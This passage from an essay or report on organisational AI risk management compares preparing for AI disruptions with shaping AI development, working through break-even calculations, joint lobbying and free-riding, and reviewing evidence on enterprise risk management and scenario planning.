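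The retailer can use this method without an exact forecast. If the true chance is 2 percent, the second supplier saves $600,000 a year on average, so the retailer overspends by $400,000. If the chance is 10 percent, it saves $3 million, and going without it would leave the retailer $2 million worse off. A retailer that finds both figures plausible has good reason to pay for the second supplier, especially if a $50 million loss could bankrupt it.

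Now suppose the retailer could spend $200,000 on persuading the government to give customers more notice before it restricts a model, so that they could avoid the loss. To break even, the campaign would have to reduce the chance of the $50 million loss by 0.4 percentage points, for example from 5 percent to 4.6 percent. No one can measure a change that small, but managers can ask whether 250 such campaigns would prevent even one loss. For most companies acting alone, the answer is probably no, just as one customer's share of a developer's revenue is usually too small to matter.

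The order of the calculations matters too. Once the retailer has a second supplier, a failure would cost it $20 million instead of $50 million, so the same campaign would have to reduce the chance of failure by a full percentage point to justify its cost. Likewise, a successful campaign makes a failure less likely, which makes the second supplier less valuable.

Cheap requests are different. If asking for better exit terms takes $2,000 of a lawyer's time, the retailer should usually ask.

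### Why shaping works better jointly

Suppose 100 retailers each face the same $50 million loss, and the $200,000 campaign would reduce the chance of that loss by 0.1 percentage points. Each retailer would gain $50,000 on average, so none would pay for the whole campaign. Together they would gain $5 million, 25 times the campaign's cost. If they split the bill, each would pay $2,000 and break even if the campaign reduced the chance by only 0.004 percentage points.

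Each retailer would still do slightly better by letting the others pay for the campaign, because a longer notice period would protect every customer, including those that contributed nothing. Economists call this free-riding. If enough retailers try it, the campaign never happens and all of them lose. Free-riding is much less of a problem for actions that prepare a company, since the company that pays for a second supplier gets most of the benefit.

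A trade association that already collects fees can reduce the problem. It can also give members benefits that outsiders do not get, such as model contract clauses or shared tests of suppliers. Sometimes one large company gains enough to pay for the whole campaign itself. A company with $500 million at stake would gain $500,000 from the same 0.1-point reduction, more than the campaign costs. But a company that pays for the campaign will probably also choose what to ask for, and smaller members may have different needs.

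Joint work also carries legal risk. Companies can usually lobby and comment on standards together, but an agreement to boycott a developer could break antitrust law, so the association needs legal advice before organising a boycott.

An organisation should act alone when it will receive most of the benefit, as when it negotiates its own contract, and work through a group to change rules that affect everyone. Kaplan and Mikes add that organisations with different risks can share preparations. A university exposed to hurricanes and another exposed to earthquakes could back up each other's data every night. Two banks with different AI suppliers could agree to handle some of each other's urgent enquiries, if privacy law allows it.

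### What RAND asks of business and civil society

Cibralic and colleagues offer a broader division of labour in their 2026 study for RAND, which drew on published work, interviews with practitioners and five tabletop exercises. They see three roles for organisations outside government:

- Companies that develop or use AI manage its technical and operational risks.
- Large buyers, investors, insurers and industry groups reward safer practices.
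- Employers, unions, charities and community groups help people cope with the changes, for instance through retraining and reliable information.

The study distinguishes minimum steps from later ones that need coordination, and its recommendations are more demanding for some organisations than for others. Frontier developers, cloud providers and companies that use AI in high-risk ways could have separate AI risk teams, formal routes for raising concerns and documented safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for its purpose. A smaller user could begin by making an executive responsible for AI, listing its AI uses, quickly sorting those uses by risk, and giving a person a way to override the system when the consequences are serious.

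This is a realistic start for a small company that uses AI, but the thirty-person accounting firm that has banned AI would have an empty list, with nothing to sort or override. It could meet the minimum in ten minutes without becoming any safer. The list should therefore also include suppliers that depend on AI and ways other people's AI could hurt the firm.

The commentary *Beyond Regulation* objects that RAND relies too heavily on organisations that use AI and on voluntary governance. The objection has some force, because a hospital's override button does not affect how a developer trains its next model. But the steps RAND proposes do not depend on a new law, and the hospital needs the button whether or not such a law is passed.

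### A small firm, a bank and a public agency

The **accounting firm** has no risk department, so one partner can own the whole programme and keep it on a single page. The firm should first start calling clients back on a known number before changing any payment details. At ten minutes a call and five calls a week, this takes about 43 hours a year, which costs about $2,600 at $60 an hour. If the rule would prevent a $100,000 theft, it is worth the cost when the annual chance of that theft is above 2.6 percent. The partner should also keep an offline copy of the firm's files, ask the scanning contractor what it would do without its AI model, and compare the firm's prices with its rivals' every quarter. Shaping AI development should take no more than a few hours a year, mainly through the accountants' professional body.

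The **regional bank** needs the full sequence because the same event could harm several departments, and because the bank answers to a board and a regulator. Kaplan and Mikes think a bank's risk managers should work alongside the people who take the risks, but warn that they may come to identify with the business they are meant to question. A risk manager who sits with the bank's AI team should therefore also report to the chief risk officer. The bank has more opportunities for shaping than the accounting firm because, besides having a trade association, it meets regularly with its regulator, which can raise the same concern with every bank at once.

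A **public agency** that pays benefits cannot close an unprofitable service or tell people to go elsewhere. Xavier suggests sorting its AI uses by type of risk, sensitivity of the field and whether mistakes can be reversed. An agency can correct a misspelled letter the next day, but a family wrongly refused money for food may suffer harm that a later payment cannot undo. Xavier also argues that public bodies cannot pass their responsibility to a vendor, and that they should set triggers in advance that automatically tighten access, start an independent review, increase human oversight or suspend the AI's use.

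Procurement rules may stop an agency from changing suppliers quickly, so it needs earlier triggers for switching or a second contract already in place. It should also include claimants' losses in its break-even calculation, which justifies many precautions that would not be worthwhile for a company counting only its own money. Xavier synthesised his framework from other work and acknowledges that he has not tested it.

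### Does ERM improve results?

Companies that practise ERM tend to have higher market values. *The Value of Enterprise Risk Management* (Hoyt and Liebenberg, 2011) compared American insurers using Tobin's Q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the replacement cost of its assets. Insurers with ERM had a Q about 20 percent higher. For two otherwise similar insurers with the same assets, that would mean a market value of about $1.2 billion with ERM, compared with $1 billion without it.

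Selection bias is a problem here because companies choose whether to adopt ERM. In an earlier version of the paper, Hoyt and Liebenberg (2010) found that adopters tended to be larger, with more institutional shareholders and less debt. Such companies might have been worth more even without ERM. The study reduces this bias by jointly estimating the choice to adopt ERM and the effect of ERM on value, but it could not correct for everything. For example, a capable chief executive might both introduce ERM and run the rest of the business well.

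*The Valuation Implications of Enterprise Risk Management Maturity* found that between 2006 and 2011, companies with mature programmes were worth about 25 percent more than those without. Senior executives' involvement was among the features most closely linked to value. This supports giving each trigger a senior owner, but engaged executives could also raise a company's value in many other ways.

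Most further studies also find higher values at companies with ERM, according to a review chapter by Hoyt and Liebenberg (2025). They report that companies also adopt ERM under pressure from regulators and other outsiders. *From Risk to Value* covers 79 studies from 2000 to 2024, but repeating a comparison does not remove a bias that the studies share. According to *The relationship between enterprise risk management and managerial judgement in decision-making* (Crawford and Jabbour, 2024), much less is known about how ERM affects what managers decide.

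A gain of 20 percent seems too large to come from risk management alone. Good companies are probably more likely to adopt ERM, and ERM probably also helps them somewhat. None of this evidence concerns frontier AI.

### Does scenario planning improve decisions?

The evidence on scenario planning is more directly about decisions. For *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) ran three workshops with transport executives and officials who were advising on real American investments. The experts made recommendations and said how confident they were in them. They then studied one scenario for the next 30 years, discussed several, and answered the same questions again.

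In a scenario workshop at a state transport department, experts changed their recommendation or their confidence in 189 of 343 cases. But the number of times they were highly certain barely changed, from 158 before the workshop to 157 after it. Experts became more favourable towards an investment if it did well in the scenario they used and less favourable if it did badly. So whoever writes the scenarios can influence the decision, perhaps without meaning to.

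In another workshop, experts chose how to fund projects. After discussing several scenarios, more of them preferred to give regions money not tied to particular projects, and fewer wanted to fund specific projects immediately. Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi (2016), in *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, conclude that scenarios do not necessarily cure overconfidence but can encourage flexible strategies.

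The workshops had no control group, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had some of the same effects. The researchers also tested only a single use of the method and did not follow the investments to see whether the new choices were better. An earlier study by another group linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profits, but Phadnis and colleagues point out that stronger companies may be more likely to use it.

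Schoemaker and Phadnis describe a chemical company they call Alchemy, which tested its Asian supply chain strategy against four scenarios in about 2011. By mid-2014 it was making good progress on the projects that suited most scenarios and suspending those that suited only one. At an American water utility, by contrast, operational managers did not know what to do with the scenarios they received, and few wanted to repeat the exercise ten years later. These case studies suggest that a scenario should lead to a specific decision with an owner, though two cases are too few to show how often scenarios help.

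The evidence justifies a modest programme. A small firm should not hire consultants to write four scenarios in the hope of raising its value by 20 percent. It can justify a second supplier or a call-back rule from its own costs and losses, without these studies.

### Are the worst outcomes beyond any firm's planning?

Some AI outcomes would be equally bad however a company prepared. If AI killed everyone, for example, a company with two suppliers would be no better off than a company with one. Such outcomes give no reason to prefer one preparation plan over another, so the choice depends on futures in which the plans lead to different results, such as losing access to an AI model for a month or facing a wave of fraud.

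A more practical version of this objection is that companies prepare for familiar events and miss new ones. *Novel Risks* (Kaplan, Leonard and Mikes, 2020) argues that routine risk management often prevents companies from recognising unfamiliar risks. It recommends setting up teams and processes in advance for unexpected events. The bank could appoint five senior people who can meet within two hours, with authority to spend up to $500,000 and suspend any automated service, whatever caused the event.

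Companies can also protect their finances without predicting the cause of a crisis. *Risk as strategy* (Calandro, 2020) suggests hedging large financial exposures while markets are calm. This could protect the bank's investments from an AI-related crash, but it would not restore a payment system. The hedge is also worthless if the company on the other side fails too.

### Does private preparation weaken collective action?

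Preparing for a loss can weaken a company's interest in campaigning with others to prevent it. A second supplier reduces the retailer's possible loss from $50 million to $20 million, and the retailer's interest in a joint campaign falls by the same proportion. The companies that can afford the best preparations are often the ones regulators listen to most, so if they lose interest, small firms that still have no alternative could suffer.

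Even if all 100 retailers bought second suppliers, the shared campaign would still be worth its cost if it reduced the chance of a failure by 0.01 percentage points. Free-riding is a greater obstacle to the campaign than preparation is, and it exists whether or not the retailers prepare. Preparation can even make an organisation more willing to speak up, because a customer with a tested alternative has less to fear from offending its supplier.

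Refusing to prepare for AI risks would be a poor way for an organisation to show its commitment to influencing AI development. A bank that leaves its customers unprotected against voice-cloning fraud gives developers almost no extra reason to change, and it will pay for the fraud itself. It would do better to set aside a small budget each year for influencing AI development, before it decides what to spend on preparation, and give the money to a group that can still use it after the bank itself has become less worried.

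The break-even rule for shaping also leaves out harm to other people. A retailer that counts only its own potential loss of $50 million would ignore a danger that could cost the public $50 billion, even if a joint effort could reduce it cheaply. Its directors can decide to contribute for the public's sake, but most companies will probably contribute too little unless a law or regulator requires them to contribute more.
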